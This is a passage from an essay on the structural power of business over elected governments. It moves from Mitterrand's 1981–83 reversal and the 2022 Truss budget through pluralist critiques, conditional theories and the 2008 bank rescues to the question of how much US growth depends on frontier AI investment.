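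Money began to leave the country. The New Statesman puts the outflow at two billion francs a day, which must describe the worst days, because a full year at that rate would have come to roughly a fifth of French national output. It also describes an "investment strike" by private firms. Parliament did not complete the nationalisation law until February 1982, nine months after the election, and until then an owner had little reason to invest in a company the state was about to buy. Those nine months are the period of anticipation in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model. Firms therefore had ordinary reasons to wait, and their waiting need not have been a deliberate act like the conscious "capital strikes" that Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) identify in the Obama years.

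The European Monetary System tied the franc to the German mark within narrow limits, and France had to devalue three times between 1981 and March 1983. According to Phenomenal World (2021), the government froze wages and spending alongside the second devaluation, in June 1982. In March 1983 Mitterrand decided to keep the franc in the system and accept austerity, over the objections of left-wing ministers. The New Statesman puts the austerity measures at 44 billion francs in spending cuts and 40 billion in higher taxes on workers and consumers.

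The first stages of Block's scenario fit these events well. A reforming government won, speculators sold the currency, and less than two years later the government retreated. But some of the damage had little to do with what investors thought of socialism. French households spent much of their extra income on imports while recession abroad held down French exports, and the resulting trade deficit would have weakened the franc under any government. High inflation also predated the reforms. The New Statesman gives a figure of 12.6%, but inflation had already exceeded 13% in 1980 under Mitterrand's conservative predecessor.

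Investors narrowed Mitterrand's choices, but they do not fully explain the one he made. He could have taken the franc out of the monetary system and let it fall, as several of his ministers and advisers urged, though this would have made imports more expensive and caused a quarrel with West Germany. *Analyzing economic policy through social factors*, a French study of how he reached the decision, attributes it to a combination of outside economic pressure, a change in the government's own beliefs and the persistent work of advisers who favoured austerity.

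In 1983 Mitterrand gave up his attempt to spend France's way to full employment with a fixed exchange rate, but he kept the shorter working week, the longer holiday and the lower retirement age. The state also kept the banks and industrial firms until the right won the parliamentary election of 1986 and began to sell them. Private enterprise is the first item on Lindblom's list of grand issues, so nationalisation ought to have been the policy that investors punished until the government dropped it. That the government dropped its spending policy instead is more damaging for Kalecki, because spending was his way out. It failed in an open economy, where a government that creates jobs by spending still needs foreigners to hold its currency.

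### Britain, September 2022

Investors also turned against a government whose programme was close to the opposite of Mitterrand's. On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, finance minister under the new Conservative prime minister, Liz Truss, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. He proposed to abolish the top rate of income tax and cancel a planned rise in corporation tax from 19% to 25%. The Confederation of British Industry, the country's main employers' organisation, welcomed the plan. Kwarteng did not say how he would pay for the plan and published no independent forecast, although inflation was close to 10% and the government had just promised to subsidise household energy bills.

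By the following Monday the pound had touched a record low of about $1.03. The interest rate on thirty-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% in less than a week. Many pension funds had used these bonds as security in financial contracts, and when bond prices fell they had to sell more bonds to raise cash quickly. Their sales are a good example of punishment without intent, because the fund managers needed the cash whatever they thought of Liz Truss.

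The Bank of England offered on 28 September to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, and eventually bought about £19 billion. Voters felt the effects through their mortgages, as the average rate on a new two-year fixed loan passed 6% in early October. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October and restored the rise in corporation tax the same day. She announced her resignation six days later, 44 days after taking office.

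Companies therefore ended up with the higher tax that the government had tried to spare them, which shows that the mechanism does not always serve business. Investors punished the budget because they expected more borrowing and higher inflation, both of which reduce the value of bonds. Mitterrand's first budget had given investors the same two reasons to sell, though it was meant to benefit very different people.

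Bondholders are capitalists too, so Marxists can fairly say that capital won in both countries. This does not defend Lindblom's version of the theory, which is about business managers and the jobs they provide. In September 2022 employers wanted lower taxes and lenders wanted sound public finances. The lenders prevailed because the government needed their money at once and they could sell their bonds within minutes. A manufacturer who dislikes a budget may take years to build less, and by then the government may have lost office for some other reason. So although the British case is strong evidence that markets can punish a government automatically, it is weak evidence that employers can.

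Still, the mechanism is biased toward people with assets, because it responds to losses they expect to suffer. If Kwarteng had paid for the same tax cuts by taking £45 billion a year from pensions and disability benefits, bondholders would have had much less reason to sell, and the people who lost the money would have had no investments to withdraw.

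## The pluralist reply: business often loses

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, although the industry protested that it did not know how. The federal government also set up the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which together had authority over almost every factory in the country. *The Corporate Class in American Politics* quotes a description of the 1960s and 1970s as a "string of political defeats" for corporations. Lindblom published *Politics and Markets* near the end of this period, and his critics doubted that business could have lost so much if it held a privileged position.

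### A decade of defeats

David Vogel, an American political scientist, made the fullest case in *The Power of Business in America* (1983). He points out that Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the 75 years before, and that business initiated only a handful of them. He disputes four claims that Lindblom shared with other critics of corporate power:

- business decides what reaches the political agenda
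- it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits of policy
- elected officials have to keep up business confidence
- companies are better than their rivals at raising money, working together and shaping opinion

The defeats weaken the first claim most. Crenson's study of how U.S. Steel's reputation had kept air pollution off the political agenda in Gary came out in 1971. Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act by then, so whatever kept the issue off the agenda in Gary had not worked nationally.

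The third claim implies that business should have the most influence when jobs are scarce. Yet Vogel thinks its influence was probably lowest during the recession of 1974–75, soon after the Arab oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation.

A count of new laws exaggerates business's losses, because companies later recovered some of what they had lost. Carmakers repeatedly obtained delays in the emissions standards. In 1977 Congress postponed the limits again after the companies warned that they would have to stop production, a response consistent with Lindblom's argument.

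Companies also learned to organise. In the late 1970s more than a hundred organisations worked together to defeat a bill that would have let building workers picket a whole construction site over a dispute with one employer. Companies would have had much less reason to organise if officials had been looking after business unprompted.

### A fixed privilege and a changing record

Companies controlled investment in 1955, 1970 and 1980, but Washington treated them very differently in those years. A constant privilege cannot explain the difference. Vogel (1987), in *The new political science of corporate power*, sets out the pluralist alternative, in which business power depends on public opinion, the state of the economy, the political skill of particular companies and the strength of rival groups.

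Lindblom allowed that the privilege could grow or shrink, so the objection does not refute him. But he never specified what makes it change, and the pluralists did. One of the causes they identified, however, fits his theory better than theirs. Vogel's later book *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) argues that voters ask more of business when they take prosperity for granted and less when they worry about the economy. An official who gives way to companies because voters fear for their jobs is behaving as Lindblom predicted.

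Political skill fits the pluralist account better. American drug companies used to receive large tax breaks for manufacturing in Puerto Rico. Wilson (2001), reviewing a study of them by Sandra Suárez, explains that the companies failed to mobilise fully in the 1970s and that Congress restricted the breaks. In 1986 and 1993 they campaigned much harder and protected more of the breaks. The island needed the factories throughout, so its dependence cannot account for the change. The case is an imperfect test of Lindblom's argument, though, because Puerto Rico's residents have no vote in congressional elections and could not punish Congress for lost jobs.

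### Who else can withhold something?

In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), Vogel argues that Lindblom exaggerates how much investment decisions matter to the economy, underestimates what politicians can do to influence them, and forgets that businesspeople are not the only ones who need inducements to do their jobs.

Vogel cites a figure from *The Economist* that companies with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This weakens any claim that a few giant corporations control the economy. It does little to weaken Lindblom's argument about automatic punishment, since the owner of a small restaurant also decides whether to expand.

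The second point is stronger. Congress restored a tax credit for new machinery in 1971, a year after it passed the Clean Air Act. The credit was an inducement in Lindblom's sense, but the companies that received it still lost on pollution, because the law stayed in force. A government that can encourage investment with a tax credit does not have to let business veto its other policies.

Workers can also punish a government by withholding what they supply. In 1974, British coal miners' overtime ban put most of industry on a three-day week, and when they voted to strike, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. Lindblom's defenders can answer that the miners had to organise and give up pay, whereas investors can hold back without organising. But nurses who dislike their pay can also leave one at a time, and the health minister must then find more money or close wards.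 The power to punish a government without organising is therefore less peculiar to business than Lindblom thought. Business can still do wider damage, because a general fall in investment eliminates jobs in most industries at once, while nurses who leave damage one service.

### Liberty and public functions

Libertarians objected to an earlier step in Lindblom's argument, the premise that decisions about investment and employment are public functions. Robert Hessen edited a collection of replies to him, *Does Big Business Rule America?* (1981). In his introduction, excerpted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Hessen argues that the difference between democracy and dictatorship is "bogus" if politics decides everything. People lose the freedom to pursue their own interests, he writes, whether the dictator is Mao Tse-tung or "a majority of the voters".

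On this view, someone who decides against building a factory is exercising a liberty, and calling that decision a public function because other people depend on it begs the question. Many private choices have large public effects. When couples have fewer children, schools close and pension systems run short of money. Many governments pay families to encourage them to have more children, but hardly anyone concludes that parents hold a public office.

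This is a good objection to Lindblom's judgement that the corporation does not fit democracy, because that judgement depends on some reason why executives should answer to the public. It does not affect his prediction about officials, because a minister who will lose votes if a factory closes has the same motive to please its owner whether the owner is performing a public function or exercising a private right. A libertarian could even agree that governments defer to investors and welcome this deference as a check on what majorities can take. Hessen was also unfair to suggest that Lindblom would leave no room for private choice. Lindblom valued markets as a way to coordinate an economy, and his complaint was about the large corporation.

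### When business unites

Vogel's decade was unusual, and a critic could suspect him of choosing it for that reason. Mark Smith looked for a general pattern in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to find issues on which business as a whole took the same side. The Chamber's members include large and small companies from many industries, so it can rarely take a strong stand without angering some of them. When it does take one, businesses probably agree. Typical examples of such issues are labour law, workplace safety and employers' health costs.

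Smith found that business was more likely to lose when it was united than when it was divided. Wilson explains that the issues that unite business also draw more opposition. Few people notice a tax rule that helps a single industry, but when a proposal affects every employer in the country, unions and consumer groups see how much is at stake and rouse public opinion against business. Elected politicians then have a strong reason to follow the voters.

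Smith also tested the dependence argument directly and found no sign that policy shifts towards business when the economy is weak. Wilson, who broadly shares Smith's conclusions, thinks Smith relies too heavily on this test. Smith's evidence is the lack of a statistical link between economic downturns and politicians' willingness to ignore public opinion. But both public opinion and the direction of policy are hard to measure, and poor measurement often hides a real link. Swank's data on company taxes did show a small effect of this kind.

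Smith still worried about the many technical issues on which business has no serious opponent. He also argued that companies had moved public opinion in their favour by funding think tanks from the 1970s onwards, a modern version of Lindblom's circularity. Wilson warns that the correlation between the funding and the shift in opinion could be spurious.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Smith's method could identify only the issues that united business. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a fair sample of everything lobbyists work on. They picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to pay for clinical social workers who treat patients in nursing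 homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides" and followed every issue for about four years to see which sides got what they wanted.

They then checked how often the side with more of a given resource won.

| Resource | Issues compared | Won by the side with more |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
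| Spending on lobbying | 64 | 52% |
| Financial resources of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies at the top of government | 31 | 45% |

Baumgartner and colleagues write that if money bought influence, the split should be more like 80/20, or at least 60/40. Their sample of 64 issues is big enough to rule out 80/20 but not 60/40, because the figure for lobbying expenditure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

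They attribute the weak link mainly to rich and poor groups often being on the same side. For example, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign against a 3% tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War of 1898, and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to join it. No organised group opposed them. Only two House members voted against repeal, but the Senate had other priorities, the budget surplus disappeared, and the bill died. On six in ten of the issues studied, nothing had changed after four years.

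Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, went back to the same issues and compared business with citizen groups. Four of them summarised the results for Good Authority. Business and citizen groups did equally well when they faced opposition. When business was unopposed, it usually got what it wanted, such as money for Army helicopters, but officials mostly ignored citizen groups even when nobody opposed them. Campaigners for changes to criminal justice, for example, had no organised opponents and still achieved almost nothing. Business also has the money to pursue many issues at once, so it can lose a fair number of public battles and still do well overall.

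Results from Brussels look even worse for business. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 70 legislative proposals from the European Commission and the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups. Laws moved policy closer to what citizen groups wanted and further from what business wanted, especially where conflict was high. But the study measured success against the law as it stood before each proposal. The Commission mostly proposes new regulation and avoids proposals it expects to fail, so business nearly always started on the defensive and could at best limit its losses. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall acknowledge that they could not count proposals that business had kept off the agenda.

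### The fights that never start

That omission is the main complaint in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, where Pierson accuses political scientists of looking for power in the wrong places. He compares Smith's cases to the tip of an iceberg, since Korpi's point about well-matched opponents applies to them too. Similarly, parties to a lawsuit tend to settle cases with an obvious winner and take the doubtful ones to trial, so plaintiffs may win about half of all trials even if the law strongly favours one side. Business could therefore win about as often as it loses in Washington even if power is distributed very unevenly.

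Baumgartner and colleagues largely accept this. They note that existing policy may already reflect the advantages of groups that won in earlier decades, and that many issues never come up. Pierson compares existing law to a share price. Just as the price already reflects what investors know about a company, the law already reflects the past influence of powerful groups, so there is no reason to expect those groups to keep winning unless their power is still growing.

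The lobbying studies also measure instrumental power, whereas Lindblom's claim is about structural power. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* (Woll 2019) argues that lobbying is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain firms' hold over politics. The finding that money buys few victories in Washington is a serious problem for explanations of corporate power based on campaign finance, but a much smaller one for Lindblom's.

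Vogel's evidence is harder to dismiss in this way. Pierson can explain why business wins only half its fights, but between 1965 and 1975 new issues reached the agenda and business lost on them. Lindblom's defenders have to say that pollution and product safety are secondary issues. Some grand issues were also debated publicly in those years. Vogel cites debates about national economic planning and federal charters for large corporations, neither of which Congress enacted. Lindblom would have expected that outcome, but it would also have happened if most Americans had disliked both proposals.

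### What would count against Lindblom

Together, these replies could make the thesis impossible to refute. Its defenders can treat a business victory as evidence of privilege, dismiss a defeat as a secondary issue, and explain the absence of a fight by saying that business suppressed it.

Pierson argues that hidden power becomes visible over time. He recommends studying several rounds of a conflict, including how the existing rules came about, and praises John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness*, a history of a poor Appalachian mining valley, as a model. If people in such a valley stay quiet because they fear a company, they should begin to complain when its power weakens. If they don't, fear was probably not the reason. But business does not win in all of Pierson's examples. In one, the deregulation of American airlines, the winners entrenched their victory, as Pierson says, but the losers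 were large corporations. Deregulation abolished the agency where the established carriers had most influence and exposed them to competition that drove many of them out of the market.

The same approach works for officials. A minister who drops a plan for fear of losing investment has usually discussed that fear with somebody, so drafts, memos or memoirs should mention it. If the archives show that ministers dropped such plans because voters disliked them, Lindblom is wrong about those cases. His defenders might reply that fear of losing investment kept officials from even considering some plans. Without further evidence, nobody could distinguish those cases from ones where no one wanted the plan, so they should not count in his favour.

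Lindblom's theory implies that officials will defer more to companies that can easily withhold investment than to companies that cannot. A quarry has to stay where the stone is, while an electronics firm can put its next plant in another country. If governments regulated both equally lightly, something other than fear of losing investment would have to explain it, perhaps lobbying or a general sympathy for business.

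A West German law of 1976 provides a separate test of the claim about grand issues, since Lindblom's list of them includes corporate autonomy. The law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Employers opposed it and challenged it in the constitutional court, which ruled against them in 1979. The law is still in force, and Germany remained Europe's largest industrial economy. Lindblom's defenders can point out that shareholders' representatives in practice choose the board's chair, who has a tie-breaking vote. But a grand issue still reached the agenda of a capitalist democracy, and business lost a good part of what it wanted to keep.

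## The conditional view: structural power that varies and runs both ways

The pluralists showed that companies' success in Washington rose and fell from decade to decade, and Lindblom never explained why their privilege would vary in this way. Some political scientists have since tried to explain the variation while keeping the idea of structural power. They agree that governments depend on private investment, but think how much they depend on it varies between firms, countries and periods. They also stress that companies depend on governments.

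### Why American business lost ground in the 1930s

*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) starts from a puzzle about the United States. By 1929 the country was the world's leading economic power, yet it had almost none of the social insurance that many less industrialised European countries had already introduced. Six years later Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up national old-age insurance and led every state to insure workers against unemployment. It is hard to explain why the Act passed if business always dominates, or why so little passed before it if business is an ordinary lobby.

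Their answer depends on which level of government made the decisions. Before the Depression, the states set social policy. Manufacturers could move between states much more easily than between countries, so a state that taxed employers to pay for pensions risked losing factories to its neighbours.

The laws that states did pass fit this explanation. Compensation for workplace accidents spread quickly after 1910, when a survey by the National Association of Manufacturers found 95% of employers in favour. Pensions, which employers opposed, remained rare. Six states had pension laws by 1929, but these left the decision to each county, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received anything. Minimum wages for women passed mostly in states with little industry. States were generally willing to spend money, since state and local spending on schools and roads rose about ninefold between 1902 and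 1927.

Industrial states also had the best-organised manufacturers, so lobbying could explain some of this pattern. Lobbying less easily explains the states' repeated attempts to agree on common labour laws, which make sense if each state feared that the others would undercut it.

The Depression weakened employers in two ways. Private investment had already collapsed, so employers had less left to withhold, as Block's theory would predict. Policymaking also shifted to Washington, and no company could escape a federal payroll tax by moving to another state. Hacker and Pierson give more weight to the shift to Washington.

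Employers now had to rely on instrumental power, and they had little success with it. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on the Act's advisory council, estimated that about 5% of employers wanted anything like the Act. Employer groups made three visible attempts to change the bill, including one to exempt firms with their own pension plans, and all three failed. Southern employers did better because their representatives held powerful positions in Congress. Congress excluded farm and domestic workers from the insurance programmes, and so excluded about three-fifths of black Americans.

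The political scientist Peter Swenson argues instead that the reformers designed the Act to suit what large employers would come to accept. By 1939, only 17% of executives in a *Fortune* survey wanted to repeal it. Hacker and Pierson reply that employers were adapting to a defeat. Many later found, for instance, that they could subtract the public pension from the one they had promised their own staff. A private remark from 1934 supports Hacker and Pierson. Robert Lund, the manufacturers' chairman, told other employers that a business advisory council was inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in".

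The claim that the move to Washington mattered most is less certain, because voters also gave the Democrats enormous majorities in 1932 and 1934. A Congress like that might have passed the Act even if employers had kept all their structural power.

Hacker and Pierson conclude that structural power mainly limits what reaches the agenda, and instrumental power works within those limits. Officials may drop an option because they fear losing investment, but that fear does not determine how they write the law they pass instead. If a legislature considers only a weak pension and a very weak one, reformers gain little when the weak one passes.

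*Not by structure alone* (2015), a study of American securities regulation, supports this division. It found evidence of structural power in regulators' initial proposals, but a weaker and more conditional effect afterwards. Firms came closest to getting what they wanted when structural and instrumental power worked together.

### Quiet politics

Business can also get the policies it wants when the public is paying little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules differed, but in each country they were the ones that managers of large firms preferred, and it made little difference which party was in power.

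Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, yet few voters follow how takeovers are regulated. Culpepper calls policymaking that voters ignore quiet politics. Legislators and reporters who know little company law defer to managers' expertise, and governments often leave the drafting to committees on which managers sit. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, describes his example of the Peters Committee, chaired by a former chief executive in the Netherlands in 1997. Unions had no seat on it. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations for better corporate governance. Scholars of corporate finance regard the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their takeover defences, which was what they most wanted.

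His general claim is that business loses its disproportionate influence as voters come to care about an issue. Executive pay was once a technical matter, but when it began to anger people, politicians had a reason to learn the details and oppose the managers.

Business sometimes wins even when an issue is well publicised. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper discusses several Swiss referendums in which voters limited executive pay and immigration against the wishes of a united business community. But voters rejected an inheritance tax after business associations presented it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. He also notes that the public can follow only a few issues at once. A company may therefore lose a well-publicised vote and recover much of the loss when officials write the detailed rules.

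Quiet politics is mostly a theory of instrumental power. Public attention makes it riskier for a politician to be seen giving in to a factory's owner, but it does not make the factory harder to move.

### Dependence in both directions

Companies also need things from governments, above all access to markets that governments regulate. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, therefore treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies. A state needs a firm's investment or products, while the firm needs that state's market, permits or contracts.

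Lindblom partly anticipated the conditional view. Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, recall that he once called himself a ".4 pluralist", because governments controlled policy and had a legitimacy that business lacked. Culpepper goes further by asking how power varies between particular states and firms. One company may be able to defy a government that easily disciplines its competitor.

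Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks and tried to bring finance back into national hands, while it continued to make deals with German carmakers. A theory about business in general would not explain this difference, because the banks and the carmakers were both large foreign investors. Hungary's growth, however, depended on the car factories.

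### The bank rescues of 2008

In October 2008 the British and American governments both feared that their largest banks would fail. Each wanted to add to the banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. They wanted strong banks to take public money too, because if only weak banks took it, everyone would know which banks to pull their money from. Strong banks had reason to refuse, since they benefited from being seen as different and did not want the government as a shareholder with a say over bonuses.

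On 13 October the American Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo were in comparatively good condition, and Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank did not need the money. Paulson's notes for the meeting included a warning that regulators would require a bank to take the capital even if it found the offer unappealing. All nine banks agreed that day to accept a total of $125 billion.

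The British government had announced its own plan on 8 October, naming eight large institutions. HSBC declined the public capital and moved £750 million of its own money into its British business. Barclays also declined it and raised about £7 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. That left Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, which was taking over the failing bank HBOS, so a plan for the whole industry ended up rescuing only its weakest members.

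Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014), explain the difference by where the strong banks expected to earn their money. The large American banks depended on the American market, so they could not risk a lasting quarrel with its regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, much of it in Asia, and had less to fear from the British authorities. Culpepper writes in *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US* that no healthy large bank in America "had the credibility to defy American regulators". On this point Washington had more power than the banks, although many people took the American rescue as proof that Wall Street controlled Washington.

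HSBC's power also differed from the kind Lindblom described. HSBC could refuse an offer and live with the government's displeasure, and it deliberately did so. It did not have to reduce its lending or threaten anyone's job.

Barclays fits the explanation less well, because it earned a larger share of its income in Britain than HSBC did and still avoided public capital. HSBC's refusal may have made this easier, since the government could no longer present the scheme as one every bank was joining. But Barclays had also found other investors, so a company's exit options include other sources of money as well as other countries.

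The two treasuries got very different results. The American figures below come from the Congressional Budget Office (2024), those for RBS (now NatWest) from the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest* (2025), and those for Lloyds from Retail Banker International.

| Rescue | Public money put in | Result for the treasury |
|---|---|---|
| United States: main programme of bank capital | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
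| United States: extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| United States: AIG, an insurance company | $68 billion | Loss of $15 billion |
| Britain: RBS | £45.5 billion | Loss of about £10.5 billion |
| Britain: Lloyds | £20.3 billion | Gain of about £0.9 billion |

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the American figures account for the years the government waited for its money and the risk it took, while the British figures only compare cash paid out with cash received. IFR, a financial news service, points out that the loss on RBS is far higher after adjusting for inflation. However, the broader American rescue programme lost $31 billion overall, largely because it also included mortgage relief and aid to carmakers.

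Culpepper and Reinke credit the American design with part of the better result, because it gave taxpayers a share in the recovery of strong banks as well as weak ones. Goldman Sachs, for example, repaid its $10 billion in 2009 and paid another $1.1 billion to cancel the government's right to buy its shares at a fixed price. But profits from strong banks could not have offset the British loss. If HSBC and Barclays had each taken £10 billion and the Treasury had earned 16% on it, about twice the average return on the main American programme, it would have made a little over £3 billion, less than a third of what it lost on RBS. Dependence on the home market explains well which banks could refuse government money, but most of the British loss came from the condition of RBS and the price the government paid for its shares.

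Woll (2016) offers a rival account of the rescues, in which financial firms have the most structural power when they fail to act collectively, because the government then has to stabilise the economy at public expense. In Denmark, for example, the banks jointly agreed to bear up to 35 billion kroner of the cost of a state guarantee, whereas the Irish government guaranteed almost all the debts of its main banks and eventually had to put about €64 billion into them.

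The two accounts are compatible, since Woll is mainly explaining who pays for a rescue and Culpepper and Reinke are explaining who can refuse to join one. Woll's argument means that disunity can help business, but it was a handicap in Britain after the crisis, when the government was determined to change how large banks were organised. Culpepper reports research by Scott James finding that each bank fought for its own interests, which made it easier for ministers to play them off against one another.

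### What officials believe

Stephen Bell's central argument in *The Power of Ideas* (2012) is that the structural power of business depends partly on how officials understand the threat that a company will leave. An official who does not expect a company to leave has no reason to give it anything to stay. Two governments that face the same company may therefore treat it differently, and one government may change its mind even though the company's options have not changed.

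Something like this happened in Australia in May 2010, when Kevin Rudd's government proposed a 40% tax on the unusually high profits of mining companies. Ministers had good reason to doubt warnings that the tax would reduce investment. Iron ore deposits cannot be moved to another country, and the government's economists had designed the tax so that a mine worth opening without it would still be worth opening with it. The companies suspended some projects and spent about A$22 million on a campaign against the tax. Rudd, whose popularity was already falling for other reasons, lost his job in June. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a narrower tax with the three largest mining companies, and it raised very little before a later government repealed it.

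The ore was no easier to move after those two months. Some officials may have come to believe that investment was in danger, but fear of an advertising campaign before an election would also explain the politicians' retreat.

Marsh and colleagues criticise Culpepper and Reinke for neglecting ideas, and Bell and his co-author Andrew Hindmoor for relying on them too heavily. The second criticism matters because if a company does close its factories, the jobs disappear whatever officials believed.

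### Withholding investment on purpose

Part of the theory's appeal is that automatic punishment requires no intention. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz argue that companies also withhold investment deliberately to win concessions, which they call a capital strike. In early 2011 American companies held nearly $2 trillion in cash, and President Obama publicly urged them to spend it. Some executives blamed taxes and regulation for their reluctance. But customers were also spending little, and firms that could not sell what they already made had no need to expand.

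An industry would find such a strike hard to organise because any company that broke it could take business from the rest, but a single large company doesn't have this problem. In May 2018 Amazon paused planning for a new office tower in Seattle while the city council considered taxing large employers about $500 a year for each employee, mainly to pay for housing for homeless people. The council lowered the tax to $275 and passed it. Amazon resumed work on the tower but also joined other companies in funding a campaign for a referendum on the tax, and the council repealed the tax within a month.

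Amazon's pause is better evidence of intention than the cash of 2011, because Amazon tied it to the vote and ended it soon afterwards. Later events show how quickly a company can lose its advantage. Amazon put about $1.5 million into the 2019 council elections, but the spending became an issue and most of the candidates it favoured lost. In 2020 the new council passed a much larger payroll tax on big employers, which survived.

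### Changing the exit options

If a company is powerful because it can leave, a government can try to make leaving less useful. In *Structuring Power*, Farrell and Newman (2015) argue that exit options result from political struggles, and they call the ability to shape these options structuring power. A state can use this power by extending its own rules to business done abroad or by getting other countries to change theirs. Within the United States, Congress similarly made leaving a state less useful in 1935, when it imposed the same payroll tax on employers in every state.

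European privacy law works in both ways. It restricts transfers of personal data to countries that protect the data poorly, so a company cannot escape the rules just by processing European data elsewhere. It also gives those countries a reason to adopt stricter laws. But companies can use structuring power too. In *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), Farrell and Newman describe how businesses used their influence over international accounting standards to reduce the differences between European and American rules, which made it easier for companies to move.

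The United States went further against Swiss banks that helped Americans evade tax. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, Culpepper (2016) cites Patrick Emmenegger's research on this campaign as a study of how a state can discipline firms. The bank Wegelin had no branches outside Switzerland and seemed beyond American reach. But it handled dollars through an account at another bank in the United States, and American prosecutors charged it in 2012. It pleaded guilty the next year and closed after more than 270 years in business.

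Few states could have done this. It worked because a bank can hardly operate without dollars. A small country that tried the same thing might lose the bank's business.

### Protection by satisfied users

Some companies also draw protection from the people who use their products. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), call this platform power. They study companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber, which connect very large numbers of people to goods, information or services. Users come to rely on the convenience and may turn against a politician who threatens it. The company can also reach them directly, without first persuading a newspaper or a party to take its side.

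In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies while the city studied traffic. Uber added a feature named after him to its app, which showed the long waits it said passengers would face under the limit. Many users complained to the city, which dropped the proposal within days. The case fits poorly with a simple version of quiet politics, because public attention helped the company.

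Culpepper and Thelen expect this protection to weaken when an issue leads people to think as citizens instead of consumers. A scandal over misused personal data may have this effect even if the service remains free and convenient. New York's council changed course in 2018 and froze most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles. By then the city had far more of these vehicles, and the suicides of several drivers had drawn attention to how little many drivers earned. Passengers still liked the service, but politicians were no longer thinking only of them.

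With platform power, officials fear a backlash from users rather than a loss of investment. A company with few employees and no factories in a country may still be hard to regulate there if millions of voters use its product every day.

### A checklist for judging a case

Five questions help to establish how much structural power a company has in a particular dispute.

1. **What are each side's exit options?** A company may be able to move, delay a project or raise money elsewhere. A government may be able to use another supplier, extend its rules abroad or do without the product. The side that would lose less from a break has the advantage.
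2. **What do officials believe the company will do?** Memos, drafts and testimony may show whether they feared losing investment, and later events may show whether they were right.
3. **How much attention is the public paying?** Business usually does best when voters ignore an issue, but attention can help a company whose users want to keep its product.
4. **Are the firms united?** A government can play divided companies off against one another, though in a rescue it may need them to act together and share the cost.
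5. **Are there signs of lobbying?** If officials abandoned a plan before any company objected, and their records mention investment, structural power is the likelier explanation. If they retreated after a campaign, instrumental power may be enough to explain it.

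## How far do governments depend on frontier AI companies?

A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies has to guess what it would lose if they stopped investing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, thought the United States would lose most of its economic growth. Several economists estimate a much smaller loss, and much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the same national accounts.

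### AI's share of American growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised from a first estimate of 3.4% (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. Investment in information processing equipment was already growing at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

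The national accounts don't report AI separately, so analysts estimate its contribution to growth from categories such as computers and software, and their estimates differ widely. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters in which the economy grew about 2%. Furman (2026), who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimates that the data-centre boom, which began in mid-2024, had by itself raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

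Sacks gave a higher figure than either, writing in May 2026 that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter of the year. This matches the numbers in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), which reports that information processing equipment, software, and research and development together added 1.52 percentage points to growth in a quarter when the economy grew at a rate of 2%.

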